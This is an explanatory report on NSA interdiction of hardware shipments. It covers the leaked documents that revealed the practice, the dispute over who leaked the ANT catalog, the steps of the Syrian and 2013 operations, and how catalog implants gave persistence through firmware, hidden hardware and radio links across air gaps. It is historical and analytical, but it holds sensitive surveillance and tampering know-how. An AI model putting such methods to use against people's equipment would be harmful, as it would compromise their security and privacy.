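# NSA Interdiction of Hardware Shipments: What the Leaked Documents Show

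## What was revealed, and which documents revealed it?

Leaked documents show that the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on the way to foreign buyers, hid a means of access inside, repacked the equipment and sent it on. The agency called this interdiction. The public learned of it in stages between December 2013 and January 2019, from a German news magazine, a book and an American news site. The documents probably came from more than one leaker.

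The NSA collects much of its signals intelligence (intelligence drawn from communications and computer networks) at a distance, through cable taps and remote commands. Its Tailored Access Operations (TAO) unit, which breaks into specific foreign computers and networks, handled interdiction. Der Spiegel's *Inside TAO-Tailored Access Operations* (2013) dates the unit to 1997 and compares it to a squad of plumbers called in when normal access to a target is blocked. By the mid-2000s TAO had gained access to 258 targets in 89 countries, and in 2010 it ran 279 operations. The NSA later renamed the unit Computer Network Operations. It restored the old name in the summer of 2026 (Matishak, *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*, 2026).

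### Implants, firmware and the ways in

An implant is software, firmware or a physical component that someone secretly adds to a device to give an outsider access. A beacon is a small implant that contacts its operator once the device is running. The operator can then use the connection to explore the network, among other things.

How long an implant lasts depends on where it is stored. Firmware is software stored on a device's own chips, and it runs before or beneath the operating system. The BIOS is the firmware that starts a computer and loads its operating system. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* explains that the BIOS is on a motherboard chip, not the hard drive, so erasing the drive and reinstalling the operating system leaves it untouched. Security programs running inside the operating system also have trouble seeing the BIOS. NSA developers used the word "persistence" for an implant's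 ability to survive restarts, upgrades or reinstallation of the operating system. A persistent implant in the BIOS can load new spyware onto a machine that its owner has just wiped and believes to be clean.

Der Spiegel cites a US intelligence budget that projected about 85,000 infiltrated computers worldwide by the end of 2013. The NSA's TAO teams placed by far the majority of the implants over the internet. To hack a device remotely, an attacker has to reach it through a network and find a flaw in it. Interdiction requires neither, because the attacker holds the equipment before the owner does and can add hardware as well as software. In a 2007 presentation about TAO, which The Intercept reviewed, the NSA said the purpose of supply chain operations was to access "isolated or complex networks."

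Tampering at the factory is different from interdiction, although news stories often confuse the two. A component added on the production line, or a weakness built into the design, can reach every buyer of a product, including many who don't interest the attacker and any of whom might find the alteration. Interdiction affects a single order. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that a design or manufacturing attack is highly risky for the attacker and that many less risky alternatives exist. A factory attack also usually requires an insider or the manufacturer's help. Interdiction requires neither, because the attacker alters the product after the manufacturer ships it, and this affects who is at fault.

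### The disclosures in order

Der Spiegel published two articles on December 29, 2013. The longer one, a profile of TAO, covers interdiction in only a few short paragraphs near the end. When a target ordered a new computer or accessories, TAO could divert the delivery to secret workshops called "load stations," where agents opened the package and added malware or hardware. The article quotes a top secret document that ranks these interceptions among the unit's "most productive operations."

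The companion article, *Shopping for Spy Gear* by Jacob Appelbaum, Judith Horchert and Christian Stöcker, introduced the ANT catalog, an internal NSA list of implants and surveillance tools from a division called ANT, which presumably stands for Advanced or Access Network Technology. Other NSA employees could order from it, at prices from nothing to $250,000. Its pages date from 2008 and 2009, and the tools worked against products from Cisco, Juniper, Huawei and Dell, among others. By the next day, when Appelbaum presented the tools at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg, 49 pages were public. The catalog gave outsiders their first detailed view of what the NSA might put into an intercepted device, although it did not record actual operations. It also linked the tools to interdiction, which the NSA needed to install some of them, though it could install many others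 remotely.

The next disclosure came from a large collection of agency documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied and passed in 2013 to the journalist Glenn Greenwald and the filmmaker Laura Poitras. On May 13, 2014, Greenwald published *No Place to Hide*, his book about the affair, and with it an internal NSA article from June 2010, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010). The head of a TAO office had written it for SIDtoday, an NSA news site for staff. The short article describes the practice in the agency's own words and includes two photographs. According to the captions, one shows staff opening intercepted packages and the other shows a load station implanting a beacon.

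The 2010 article also showed that the NSA was interested in network equipment. Der Spiegel had written about a target's new computer, but the TAO official who wrote the article described "computer network devices (servers, routers, etc.)," which carry or hold the data of everyone on a network. The official also mentioned one recent success, but the version Greenwald printed did not include the target's name.

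The article also did not explain how the NSA got hold of the packages. *Core Secrets* (Maass and Poitras, 2014), published on October 10, 2014 in The Intercept, the news site Greenwald and Poitras helped found, gave part of the answer. One of the Snowden documents it draws on defines supply-chain operations as "interdiction activities that focus on modifying equipment in a target's supply chain." Another, a classification guide from 2012, covers TAREX (Target Exploitation), a program through which the NSA ran its own human agents. TAREX personnel worked inside operations of the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the guide lists "supply chain-enabling" and "hardware implant-enabling" among their tasks. It places them in South Korea, Germany and Beijing, and at US embassies. Maass and Poitras point out that South Korea, Germany and China are all home to large makers of telecommunications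 equipment. The guide does not describe what the agents did there, so the link to any particular shipment is an inference.

*Core Secrets* also reported on a 2004 briefing paper that describes Sentry Owl, a program in which the NSA worked with foreign companies to make their products "exploitable for SIGINT" (signals intelligence). This differs from interdiction because the weakness is already part of the product when it leaves the company. The briefing paper names no company or product.

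In January 2015 Der Spiegel republished the 2010 article with fewer redactions, revealing that the target in the success story was the state-run Syrian Telecommunications Establishment. The magazine added no analysis, and the detail was easy to miss.

In January 2019, The Intercept reviewed what Snowden's documents contain on supply chains. It was responding to a Bloomberg Businessweek story from a few months earlier, which alleged that Chinese operatives had put malicious chips into server motherboards at the factory. The companies involved flatly denied it. The documents date from 2007 to 2013; some were new, and others had been public for years with little commentary. The most important addition was another interdiction case, from a 2013 NSA program review. At an overseas location, the agency had intercepted equipment from a manufacturer in China and fitted it with beacons. The equipment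 was destined for an internet telephone network that carried classified calls. The operation shows that the NSA could intercept shipments that neither came from an American company nor passed through the United States. The Intercept also identified the Persistence Division as the part of TAO that built the implants.

Regular publication of Snowden documents stopped in 2019, and what has come out since is fragmentary. *Some new snippets from the Snowden documents* (2023), an article on a weblog about signals intelligence, collects the previously unpublished details that Appelbaum included in his 2022 doctoral thesis. Appelbaum recalls a document that listed Cavium, an American processor designer, as a successfully "enabled" vendor. If accurate, this points to a weakness in the product rather than interdiction of a shipment. Appelbaum released no document to support the claim.

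Since December 2025, a collective called Libroot has been searching the published files for overlooked details and failed redactions. Its ten postings up to November 2026 include no new document on interdiction. The most relevant, from October 2026, concerns a passage that Der Spiegel had blacked out in an internal interview with an NSA hacker. The passage is about turning a device's Wi-Fi card into a beacon, a related technique with no stated connection to shipments.

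### Who leaked the ANT catalog?

Snowden was the source of the 2010 article, the documents behind *Core Secrets* and those that The Intercept reviewed in 2019. Writers often credit him with the ANT catalog too, but Der Spiegel did not attribute it to him, and neither the magazine nor Appelbaum has revealed who supplied it.

On July 3, 2014, the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier publicly questioned whether the catalog came from Snowden. German broadcasters had just published rules from XKEYSCORE, the NSA's system for searching intercepted internet traffic. In *NSA Targets the Privacy-Conscious for Surveillance*, Schneier (2014) wrote that he did not believe either the rules or the catalog came from Snowden's documents. Greenwald, who knew the archive, replied on Twitter that a second leaker "seems clear at this point." Smithsonian Magazine's *The NSA Seems to Have a Leaker Problem*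 reproduces his reply.

Schneier gave his reasons a month later, in *The US Intelligence Community has a Third Leaker* (2014). He attributed three disclosures to one unknown person: the catalog, the XKEYSCORE rules, and the story that the NSA had spied on the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. All three had come out through Appelbaum, Poitras and others in Germany. Snowden had said he was not the source of the Merkel story, and Greenwald had confirmed that the rules did not come from Snowden's documents. Schneier had also heard privately that the NSA knew of a second leaker. He guessed that the leaker was an NSA employee or contractor working in Germany, or someone in German intelligence with access to NSA documents.

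None of these reasons applies directly to the catalog, which Schneier included by association. That is weak evidence, since Poitras also had Snowden's files, and a document that surfaced through her circle could have come from either source.

James Bamford, a journalist who has covered the NSA for decades, had better evidence. He wrote in Wired in August 2014 that he had received unrestricted access to Snowden's cache, but that a digital search tool did not turn up some of the documents that had become public. He concluded that there must be a second leaker. Freethought Blogs' *The NSA’s nightmare of more Snowdens coming true?* (2014) quotes the passage, in which Bamford adds that Snowden refused to discuss the possibility on the record. In 2016, after an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA hacking tools, Bamford returned to the subject in a Reuters commentary,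 which Fortune (2016) summarized as the theory of a "second Snowden." This time he named the catalog and wrote that his searches of the cache had turned up no reference to it.

This doesn't prove that the catalog was missing from the cache, because an automated search can miss text inside a scanned image. But the catalog contains dozens of unusual code names, and at least one would probably have turned up if the catalog had been there. NSA officials reportedly also doubted that the web crawler Snowden used to collect documents had accessed the catalog, and they began looking for someone else.

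It is less certain how much more the unknown leaker supplied. *Are the Shadow Brokers identical with the Second Source?* (2017), from the same weblog on signals intelligence, notes that Der Spiegel credited Snowden with only one of the documents it published in December 2013, a slide about an NSA hacking system called FOXACID. It suggests that the others may have reached the magazine through Appelbaum. That seems doubtful for the paragraphs on interdiction, because the phrases Der Spiegel quoted there, "most productive operations" and networks "around the world," both occur in the 2010 article, which came from Snowden. The reporters had probably read that article, or a presentation with the same wording, and used it without crediting Snowden. A missing credit is therefore weak evidence of a different source, and the main evidence that a second person leaked the catalog is Bamford's search.

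The weblog's author also suspected a connection with the Shadow Brokers, because both they and Der Spiegel had published slides from the NSA's center in San Antonio, Texas. A single thief at that site could explain this, but there are other possible explanations, and the author later added a report hinting that Russian intelligence had run the group. In his thesis, Appelbaum refers only to "whistleblowers, known and unknown, or other anonymous insiders." As of late 2026, nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked the catalog.

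## How did an interdiction operation work?

Two NSA documents describe different parts of the interdiction process. The June 2010 NSA article begins when the agency already has the shipment and ends with the implant delivering data. A slide that the NSA (2013) prepared for an internal program review in April 2013 mostly covers the earlier work of discovering an order, tracing it and getting people into position. Together they give a nearly complete sequence, but it combines two separate operations, and the NSA may not have followed the same steps every time.

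In March 2010, TAO issued the NSA's *Computer Network Exploitation (CNE) Classification Guide* (2010), which sets secrecy rules for TAO's operations. The guide places supply chain operations under "physical subversion," which covers any break-in that depends on physical access to a device or the building that houses it. "Remote subversion" is a break-in without such access. In practice, an interdiction operation used both.

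### Finding the order

The NSA first had to learn that a target was about to receive equipment. In the 2013 case, analysts were looking for ways into "segregated networks," which their owners keep apart from other systems. Such networks are hard to hack remotely, but their owners still have to bring in new equipment from outside. The analysts discovered detailed plans for one target's classified internet telephone network. The published slide omits the target's name.

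The analysts identified an order and tracked it, apparently through at least one intermediary, to a vendor in China. They then used XKEYSCORE and another tool, CloudABR, to find "selectors," identifiers such as email addresses that the NSA uses to single out a person's communications. Using these, they arranged for TAO to hack the computers of "key support personnel." It is unclear whether these people worked for the buyer, the vendor or a company in between.

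The physical operation therefore began with surveillance and remote hacking. The slide treats detailed knowledge of the target's "method of hardware procurement" as a result in its own right, and describes the NSA and its partners as now well placed for future opportunities. A second interdiction would have been easier if the target kept using the same suppliers and intermediaries.

The 2010 article contains much less about this stage. It states only that the NSA knew the devices were going to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, and that the company would use them in its internet backbone, the high-capacity links that carry traffic between networks. The agency must have learned of the purchase somehow, possibly from intercepted emails, an informant or a partner agency.

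### Diverting the shipment

This is the least documented step. The official says shipments "are intercepted" and then redirected to a secret location, but doesn't say who intercepts or redirects them. The official thanks "Intelligence Community partners," meaning other US intelligence agencies, without naming any.

According to the 2013 slide, NSA staff drafted material for urgent cables to "overseas stations" and foreign partners to coordinate operations on the ground. A joint team from the NSA and another US agency then carried out the interdiction at an overseas location. "Station" is the usual word for a CIA post abroad, so the other agency was probably the CIA. The analysts also changed their schedule to work with the stations in near real time. A shipment can be intercepted only while it is in transit, and a long delay could make the buyer suspicious.

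Neither document names a carrier, a freight company or a customs office, and several explanations fit the evidence:

- A shipping company could have handed over the packages knowingly.
- Customs officers, who routinely hold and open packages, could have done so at the request of an intelligence service.
- An agent working in a warehouse could have diverted them without the employer's knowledge.

The cables to foreign partners make it plausible that a friendly government helped in the 2013 case. The NSA also briefed senior staff of "third party" partners, its term for cooperating foreign agencies outside those of its closest allies, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But these partners may only have supplied information or given permission. There is no comparable clue for the Syrian shipment. Maass and Poitras read the documents they published in 2014 as a sign that undercover agents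 in the field might carry out some interceptions.

The documents do not mention carriers, but this is weak evidence that carriers played no part. TAO's rules classified even the fact that it performed supply chain operations as secret. Details about targets or capabilities could require a higher classification and special compartments, which restrict information to staff with specific permission. Someone writing a short article for an internal news site would have had good reason to leave out a cooperating company's name.

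### At the load station

The two photographs in the 2010 article come from this stage. One shows an opened package, and Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) identified the equipment in it as a Cisco router. Nothing connects either photograph to the Syrian order, and the 2010 article does not name the manufacturer of the Syrian equipment.

The location of the work is unknown, and there may have been several sites. The 2013 team worked overseas, so the NSA did not have to bring every shipment to the United States. Der Spiegel used "load stations" to mean the secret workshops, but in the photo caption the term could equally mean a piece of equipment on a workbench.

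According to the 2010 article, employees of Access Operations, TAO's branch for physical access, handled the installation with support from the Remote Operations Center, whose staff normally broke into computers over a network. The article does not explain why remote hackers were involved, but the center's staff would have had to make sure that the beacon's signal could reach their systems, and testing this before the device left would have been sensible.

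According to a summary of the 2004 NSA article *Expanding Endpoint Operations*, TAO was then monitoring 100 to 150 active implants, and the new center was meant to let it monitor thousands. Most of these would have reached their targets over the internet, but the same staff could also take control of a device implanted during shipment.

The NSA presentation *Tailored Access Operations 2007* (2007) says that staff could deliver the Persistence Division's firmware and software "via a network connection or by physical interdiction." Interdiction was an alternative to installing these tools remotely.

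It is not clear what the NSA installed in either case. The official mentions beacons in the Syrian equipment but doesn't specify whether they were software, firmware or a physical component. The published text of the 2013 slide doesn't mention an implant, and the claim about beacons in that case comes from The Intercept's account. The equipment was probably altered in some way, because TAO defined supply chain operations as interdiction that focuses on modifying equipment.

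### Repacking

The 2010 article describes this step in one sentence: NSA staff repackaged the devices and put them back into transit to their original destination. The 2013 slide shows that repackaging could take considerable preparation. The NSA gave its partner agency documents it had obtained from hacked computers, and the slide describes these documents as "critical to duplicate original shipment packing."

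The word "duplicate" suggests that the team reproduced at least some of the packaging and did not just close the original box. The source does not list the documents the team used, but packing lists, labels, serial numbers and photographs would all have shown the team what the recipient expected to find. A recipient who checked the delivery against the vendor's paperwork might then have found no discrepancy, because the NSA had worked from the same paperwork.

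It is unclear how the packages left the shipping system or how they re-entered it. Someone had to return them to a carrier, and commercial shipments normally have tracking records that could show a diversion as a delay or an unexpected stop. The documents contain nothing about how the NSA dealt with this, or whether it needed to.

### Waiting for the call back

The NSA then had to wait for the buyer to receive the device, install it and connect it to a network before the beacon could make contact. In the Syrian case this took several months. The official gives no reason for the delay, but network equipment can sit in storage for a long time, and the NSA had no obvious way to speed this up. Meanwhile, it may not have known whether the device was in a warehouse, in use or in the hands of someone who had become suspicious.

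When the beacon called back, it contacted what the official calls the NSA's "covert infrastructure." According to Der Spiegel, the agency ran a hidden network of routers and servers alongside the ordinary internet, apparently including machines it had hacked. An administrator in Damascus who noticed the connection would probably not have seen an address belonging to the NSA.

A beacon of this kind needs a path out of the network. The Syrian equipment had one because it was part of an internet backbone. The classified telephone network's owner had separated it from other systems, so an ordinary beacon there might have had no route to the NSA. TAO's Field Operations Division developed ways to get data out of isolated networks, and some of the tools in the ANT catalog used radio. But the slide does not explain how the NSA planned to communicate with the equipment, or whether it ever did. The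 2013 case is good evidence that the agency could reach a shipment from China, but it is not evidence that the operation produced intelligence.

### What the Syrian equipment gave the NSA

The NSA could use the Syrian beacon's initial connection to take further control of the device and survey the surrounding network. Analysts in Requirements & Targeting, the part of TAO that studies targets, examined the results and found that the Syrian company's mobile phone network used the same backbone as its internet service. The NSA had never before broken into the mobile network, which used GSM, the dominant mobile phone standard at the time. The official called the new access "a real coup."

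The NSA got call detail records from the mobile network. A telephone company's systems create such a record when a subscriber makes or receives a call, mainly for billing. A typical record contains the two phone numbers, the time and length of the call, and the cell tower the phone was using, but not the conversation. The records of a whole network show who talks to whom and roughly where each person was at the time, and a computer can search them far more easily than it can search recordings.

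According to the official, TAO could now "automatically exfiltrate" these records from the Syrian company, meaning that the implant and the systems behind it copied the data to the NSA without an operator fetching each batch. The records showed subscribers' locations and whom they communicated with.

The NSA's access to the Syrian company then enabled it to obtain call detail records from other GSM networks in the region, along with data from GPRS, an early mobile internet service. The agency also broke into a GSM switch, the equipment that connects calls, and could copy the content of targets' conversations from it. The official does not name the other networks or explain how the NSA moved into them, but it may have used the links between telephone companies that handle roaming and international calls. The official is also unclear about whether the switch was in Syria.

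The discovery of the mobile network was unexpected, but TAO was well prepared for it. According to the 2007 presentation, the unit had already deployed GSM implants in several target networks and had used phone-locating tools "with great success." The presentation lists GPRS as still in development, and three years later the NSA obtained GPRS data, among other material, through the Syrian operation. Another TAO team worked on office telephone systems, including the protocols used for internet calls, so the unit also had expertise relevant to a target like the one in the 2013 case.

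The article was partly an advertisement. The official headed an office that planned this kind of operation, and ended by inviting colleagues to look up Access Operations on the agency's internal network. The official therefore had a reason to choose a striking success. The official does not say how many beacons never called back, how many buyers found one, or how long the access in Syria lasted.

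### Who did the field work?

TAO staff planned the operations and altered the devices, but they relied on other agencies to reach many of the places where the equipment was. The official's office, Access and Target Development, studied how targets communicated and looked for weaknesses that the NSA could exploit through physical access. According to the 2007 presentation, it was also responsible for maintaining relationships with human intelligence agencies, which gather information from agents and informants. The Field Operations Division planned and conducted operations with the FBI and other such agencies.

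TAO also had traveling teams that broke into computers and Wi-Fi networks at close range. The NSA's *Expeditionary Access Operations*, a briefing on these teams, lists military task forces and special operations planners among their customers, which suggests that the teams worked near combat zones. No published document connects them to shipments.

Der Spiegel described how other agencies helped TAO with jobs that required physical access. The CIA and FBI had informants on location, and the FBI could provide a jet to fly TAO specialists to a target, where they might need only half an hour. This arrangement would also suit interdiction, since the specialists could go to the equipment, but the magazine was describing physical access in general and did not report that specialists had traveled to intercept a shipment.

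#### TAREX

The NSA's *Target Exploitation Classification Guide* (2012) describes TAREX, the program for the agency's own human agents. The NSA funded and directed the program, the US Army's Intelligence and Security Command acted as its executive agent, and human intelligence agencies carried out the operations. A revision to one entry in the guide changed "covert" to "clandestine", with a note that only the CIA can conduct covert operations. In US usage, the government hides the existence of a clandestine operation and its own role in a covert one.

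Maass and Poitras cite a 2010 book by Anthony Shaffer, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, that describes TAREX units of two or three people gathering intelligence in Afghanistan. TAREX personnel assigned to US embassies worked under cover.

The program may have been in South Korea, Germany and Beijing for reasons other than the local equipment makers. According to the guide, the staff in Germany shared a site with the NSA's European headquarters. South Korea has large US military bases, which would be a natural location for a program with a strong Army role. Beijing is harder to explain this way, and the vendor in the 2013 case was in China. But China would be a priority for US intelligence even if it made no network equipment, and the slide does not mention TAREX.

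#### Sentry Osprey

Sentry Osprey was primarily a category of secrets about the NSA's cooperation with human intelligence agencies, although The Intercept called it a program that goes after supply chains. The NSA's *CNO Core Secrets Security Structure* lists it as one of six sets of "Exceptionally Controlled Information," and a person needed special permission to learn its contents.

A draft briefing from the mid-2000s, published as the NSA's *National Initiative Protection Program* (2014), describes the category as including the identities of agents working for the National Clandestine Service, the CIA's organization for human spying, and the places where they operated. It also lists the techniques used against targets, with "equipments/supply chain" as the example. This is the most direct documentary link between the CIA's clandestine work and supply chain operations. It strengthens the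 case that the CIA was the unnamed partner in the 2013 operation but does not prove it.

#### The Special Collection Service

The Special Collection Service is a joint NSA and CIA organization that spies from US diplomatic buildings abroad. In a March 2011 presentation, the service, which had 80 sites around the world, advertised its "home field advantage in adversary's space" and included Tailored Access in a chart of its partners (Special Collection Service, 2011). In the speaker notes to the excerpts that The Intercept published, the presenter calls the service a unique place where "we can and do blend CIA and NSA operations."

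The Intercept read the presentation as suggesting that the two agencies ran supply chain operations from embassies and consulates. That is plausible, but the slide refers more broadly to "opportunities for access, enabling, and analysis," and much of the presentation is about intercepting radio signals and analyzing networks. The service had suitable staff in a suitable kind of location for the 2013 operation, but no published document confirms that it took part.

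### Targets, vendors and locations

In both cases the NSA chose a buyer first and then targeted that buyer's equipment. One buyer was a state telecommunications company and the other was building a network for classified calls. There is no sign in either case that the agency altered a manufacturer's whole product line. The resulting surveillance could still be very broad. In the Syrian case, an operation against one company's order gave the NSA the call records of phone subscribers.

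The NSA also needed to know about the order before the equipment arrived. In the 2013 case, it found the network plans, traced the purchase and collected shipping documents in time to act. The buyer's security therefore depended on protecting its correspondence and its suppliers' computers, since guarding the equipment after delivery would have been too late. A supplier with poor security could have exposed an order that the buyer had kept secret.

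The 2013 case shows that a buyer could not avoid the risk by choosing a vendor outside the United States. Neither document mentions help from the manufacturer, but the NSA needed a lot of other help with the Chinese order, including from hackers, overseas stations, another US agency and probably a foreign government. That much effort makes far more sense for a classified telephone network that the agency had few other ways to enter than for an ordinary customer whose computers it could hack over the internet.

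## What could the implants in the ANT catalog do?

The documents about the Syrian and Chinese orders don't identify which implants the NSA installed. The ANT catalog is the best available guide to the tools TAO had around that time. For servers, routers and firewalls, it mostly offered firmware designed to keep other spyware running. A smaller number of entries were physical components, some with their own radios.

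### The catalog as a document

Each of the 49 published pages of NSA's *ANT Product Data* describes one product. A typical page has a short description, a diagram of the product in use, a price, a delivery status and a contact. The published version leaves out the contacts' names but includes their office codes, which show how ANT divided the work. One office handled implants for the BIOS and hard drives, and another handled firewalls, routers and phone software. A third built most of the hardware implants. A fourth covered wireless and mobile phone networks, and a fifth covered bugs that an operator reads with a radar beam.

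The catalog's pages date from June 2008 to April 2009. They cite a classification manual dated January 8, 2007, and some sources, including Crypto Museum's *NSA* page, mistakenly give that date for the pages themselves. The secrecy markings allowed the NSA to share the catalog with its four closest allies.

Most of the software was free, presumably because ANT could copy it for other NSA staff at no extra expense, but SOMBERKNAVE, a Windows program, cost $50,000. Hardware prices ranged from $30 each for several small bugs to $250,000 for NEBULA, a portable mobile phone base station. ANT priced some hardware only in batches, such as 50 COTTONMOUTH-I units for $1,015,000, and some pages list no price.

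Much of the catalog has little to do with shipments. Thirteen entries are equipment that operators used themselves, including radar units, fake phone towers and a handheld phone locator. Six more concern mobile phones.

### Firmware implants

Most of the firmware implants worked with a separate software implant, which did the spying or gave an operator control and usually came from another TAO team, Data Network Technologies (DNT). Restarting the device or upgrading its operating system can remove this kind of software, but ANT's firmware ran each time the device started and reinstalled it. In *Entries Tagged "hardware"*, a collection of blog posts in which he republished the catalog page by page, Schneier was struck by how many of the implants existed to help other implants persist.

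#### Firewalls and routers

JETPLOW was ANT's firmware implant for Cisco's PIX and ASA firewalls, which filter the traffic between an organization's network and the outside. It protected a DNT implant called BANANAGLEE and altered the firewall's operating system each time the firewall started. If BANANAGLEE did not support that version of the operating system, JETPLOW could install a simpler back door so that the NSA could regain full access later.

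Three other products, FEEDTROUGH, GOURMETTROUGH and SOUFFLETROUGH, protected BANANAGLEE on Juniper firewalls. Each time the firewall started, FEEDTROUGH compared its operating system with a database of known versions. If it found no match, the firewall started normally without the implant. A Juniper update could therefore disable the implant until the NSA added the new version to the database. For some Juniper models, GOURMETTROUGH supported a minimal implant that could send a beacon. SOUFFLETROUGH's back door could also send one.

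ANT also had three implants for Juniper routers: SCHOOLMONTANA, SIERRAMONTANA and STUCCOMONTANA. They were meant to preserve a DNT implant even if the owner replaced the memory card containing the router's operating system, because ANT's code was in the BIOS, which is separate from that card.

The Huawei entries describe in more detail what an operator could do with an implant. HALLUXWATER, for Huawei's Eudemon firewalls, let an operator run code on the device and read and change its memory. HEADWATER, for Huawei routers, let an operator capture and examine all the internet traffic passing through the router. According to its page, HEADWATER was part of TURBOPANDA, a joint NSA and CIA effort to exploit Huawei's network equipment. Schneier thought the Huawei tools were politically embarrassing because the United States had spent years warning China against back doors in Huawei products.

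#### Servers and hard drives

DEITYBOUNCE was a BIOS implant for Dell PowerEdge servers. It used System Management Mode, a processor state in which firmware runs while the operating system is paused and can't observe it. Manufacturers use this mode for tasks such as power control. DEITYBOUNCE used it to run briefly while Windows was loading and deliver a program that installed a software implant. The operator could set how often this happened.

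The catalog offered two ways to install DEITYBOUNCE, remotely or by interdiction. For interdiction, a "non-technical operator" could install it with a USB stick. That would have suited an operation in which another agency's officer had brief access to a server and no TAO specialist was present. A related BIOS implant, SWAP, worked on a wider range of machines, including ones running Linux and Solaris.

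IRATEMONK, which the catalog lists for desktop and laptop computers, was stored in the firmware of hard drives from Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung. Firmware runs on a drive's own small processor and controls what the drive sends to the computer. When the computer started, IRATEMONK substituted its own code for the master boot record, the first code a typical PC of that period read from its disk. Erasing the disk would not have removed IRATEMONK, because drive firmware is separate from the files a user can see and delete. IRATEMONK did not support drives in a RAID, an arrangement that combines several drives and is common in servers.

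The security researcher Nicholas Weaver questioned this design in a comment on Schneier's *IRATEMONK* (2014). He agreed that the implant would be hard to find, since the drive could show the altered boot record only at startup and a clean one to anyone who examined it later. But he thought anyone who did find it would know it came from the NSA, so ordinary-looking malware, or malware that existed only in memory and disappeared at restart, would often be a better choice. Another reader replied that installing an implant may put somebody's life at risk, so avoiding a second installation is worth a lot of effort.

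The reply is convincing for interdiction, because the NSA may get only one chance to handle a shipment, and an implant that disappeared at the first restart would waste it. But Weaver was right about the danger. The security company F-Secure reported that Kaspersky, another security company, later detected components related to IRATEMONK.

### Added hardware paired with firmware

Three entries required someone to add a component to the machine. GINSU used a card called BULLDOZER, which fitted into an expansion slot in a desktop PC. If upgrading or reinstalling Windows removed the NSA's software implant, GINSU could restore it at the next restart.

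GODSURGE was software that worked with a hardware component called FLUXBABBITT on two Dell PowerEdge models, the 1950 and 2950. The Register (2013), which used the name GODSURGE for the hardware, reported that the component connected to a debugging port and gave full access to the server. Engineers test processors through such ports, which can control the processor without going through the operating system. The price was $500, including installation. DEITYBOUNCE covered the same two models, so the NSA could either alter the BIOS or add a component.

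IRONCHEF, for an HP ProLiant server, is the clearest example of how the different kinds of implant could support one another. The NSA would have used it as follows:

1. During interdiction, staff installed three things: IRONCHEF itself in the BIOS, a hardware implant with a two-way radio, and a software implant in the operating system.
2. The buyer put the server into use, and the software implant began its work.
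3. The buyer removed the software implant, perhaps by reinstalling the operating system. IRONCHEF and the hardware implant remained.
4. From a listening post, an operator used IRONCHEF to get back into the server and find out why the software had disappeared.
5. The operator reinstalled the software from the listening post.

The fourth step would have mattered because the buyer might have reinstalled the operating system for ordinary reasons, or might have discovered the implant. If the buyer had discovered it, reinstalling the implant would have given investigators another chance to study it. Because of this sequence, a buyer could also have found spyware, removed it correctly and still had a compromised server.

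The IRONCHEF page does not give the radio's range. The hardware implant was called WAGONBED, and another catalog entry, CROSSBEAM, combined a WAGONBED board with a mobile phone module for $4,000. Some versions may therefore have been able to use the phone network, which would have allowed the listening post to be far from the server.

### Radio implants and air gaps

An air-gapped computer or network is isolated from the internet and other outside networks, so spyware on it may have no way to send out what it collects. The radio implants in the catalog provided a connection that the network's owner had not installed and did not control.

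HOWLERMONKEY was a short- to medium-range radio that ANT used as a component in other implants. It cost $750 each in an order of 40.

The COTTONMOUTH implants combined a radio with a USB connection. They were meant to provide a wireless bridge into the target's network, load attack software onto a PC and carry commands to software already there. COTTONMOUTH-II was less complete than the other two versions because it needed a separate long-range relay inside the target's equipment and more work from ANT before anyone could deploy it.

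FIREWALK was an implant located at a network socket. It could copy the traffic passing through and insert its own, which let an operator outside the network attack other computers on it. Cleaning every computer in the building would not have removed FIREWALK, because it worked on the network connection.

All of these devices needed a receiver within range. FIREWALK could pass data through other compatible implants to extend its reach, but somebody still had to place the relays or operate a receiver. An air-gapped target therefore probably required people to keep working on the ground after the shipment arrived. This would have been considerably more work than in the Syrian operation, where the beacon could use the buyer's own internet connection.

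SOMBERKNAVE, the $50,000 program, could connect an isolated Windows XP computer to a nearby Wi-Fi access point without a radio implant, by using the computer's own unused Wi-Fi hardware. It did not transmit while the owner was using the Wi-Fi. Unplugging the network cable therefore did not reliably isolate a computer that still had Wi-Fi hardware.

### Two common errors about the catalog

The table below compares eleven entries. Where ANT sold an item only in batches, the price is the average for one unit.

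| Entry | Target product | Location | Unit price | Status in 2008 | Installation named on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JETPLOW | Cisco PIX and ASA firewalls | Firmware | $0 | Widely deployed | Remote, if BANANAGLEE is already present |
| FEEDTROUGH | Juniper NetScreen firewalls | Code that runs at startup | Not given | Deployed on many targets | Neither |
| SIERRAMONTANA | Juniper M-series routers | BIOS | Not given | In development | Neither |
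| HALLUXWATER | Huawei Eudemon firewalls | Firmware | Not given | Deployed | Neither |
| HEADWATER | Huawei routers | Firmware | Not given | Ready for deployment | Remote |
| DEITYBOUNCE | Dell PowerEdge servers | BIOS | $0 | Released and deployed | Both |
| IRATEMONK | Hard drives in PCs | Drive firmware | $0 | Released and deployed | Both |
| IRONCHEF | HP ProLiant server | BIOS and added hardware | $0 | Ready for delivery | Interdiction |
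| GINSU | Desktop PCs | Software and an added card | $0 | Released and deployed | Interdiction |
| COTTONMOUTH-I | PCs with USB | USB connector | $20,300 | Expected January 2009 | Neither |
| FIREWALK | Wired networks | Network socket | $10,740 | Prototype | Neither |

The zero prices for IRONCHEF and GINSU probably cover only the software and firmware, since the added components must have cost something.

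Most of the implants in the ANT catalog are software or firmware, although people often describe the catalog as a collection of bugging hardware. Of its 49 entries, 27 are physical objects, but 13 of those are equipment that operators kept. Of the remaining 36 entries, 22 are software or firmware, and only three of those 22 depend on added hardware. The share of software and firmware is even higher for the kind of equipment that the NSA intercepted in the Syrian case. Twelve entries target particular models of firewall, router or server, and ten of them, all but IRONCHEF and GODSURGE, are firmware or software alone.

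Anyone checking a delivery by opening the case and looking for an unfamiliar component would have missed the implants in those ten entries, because they added no components.

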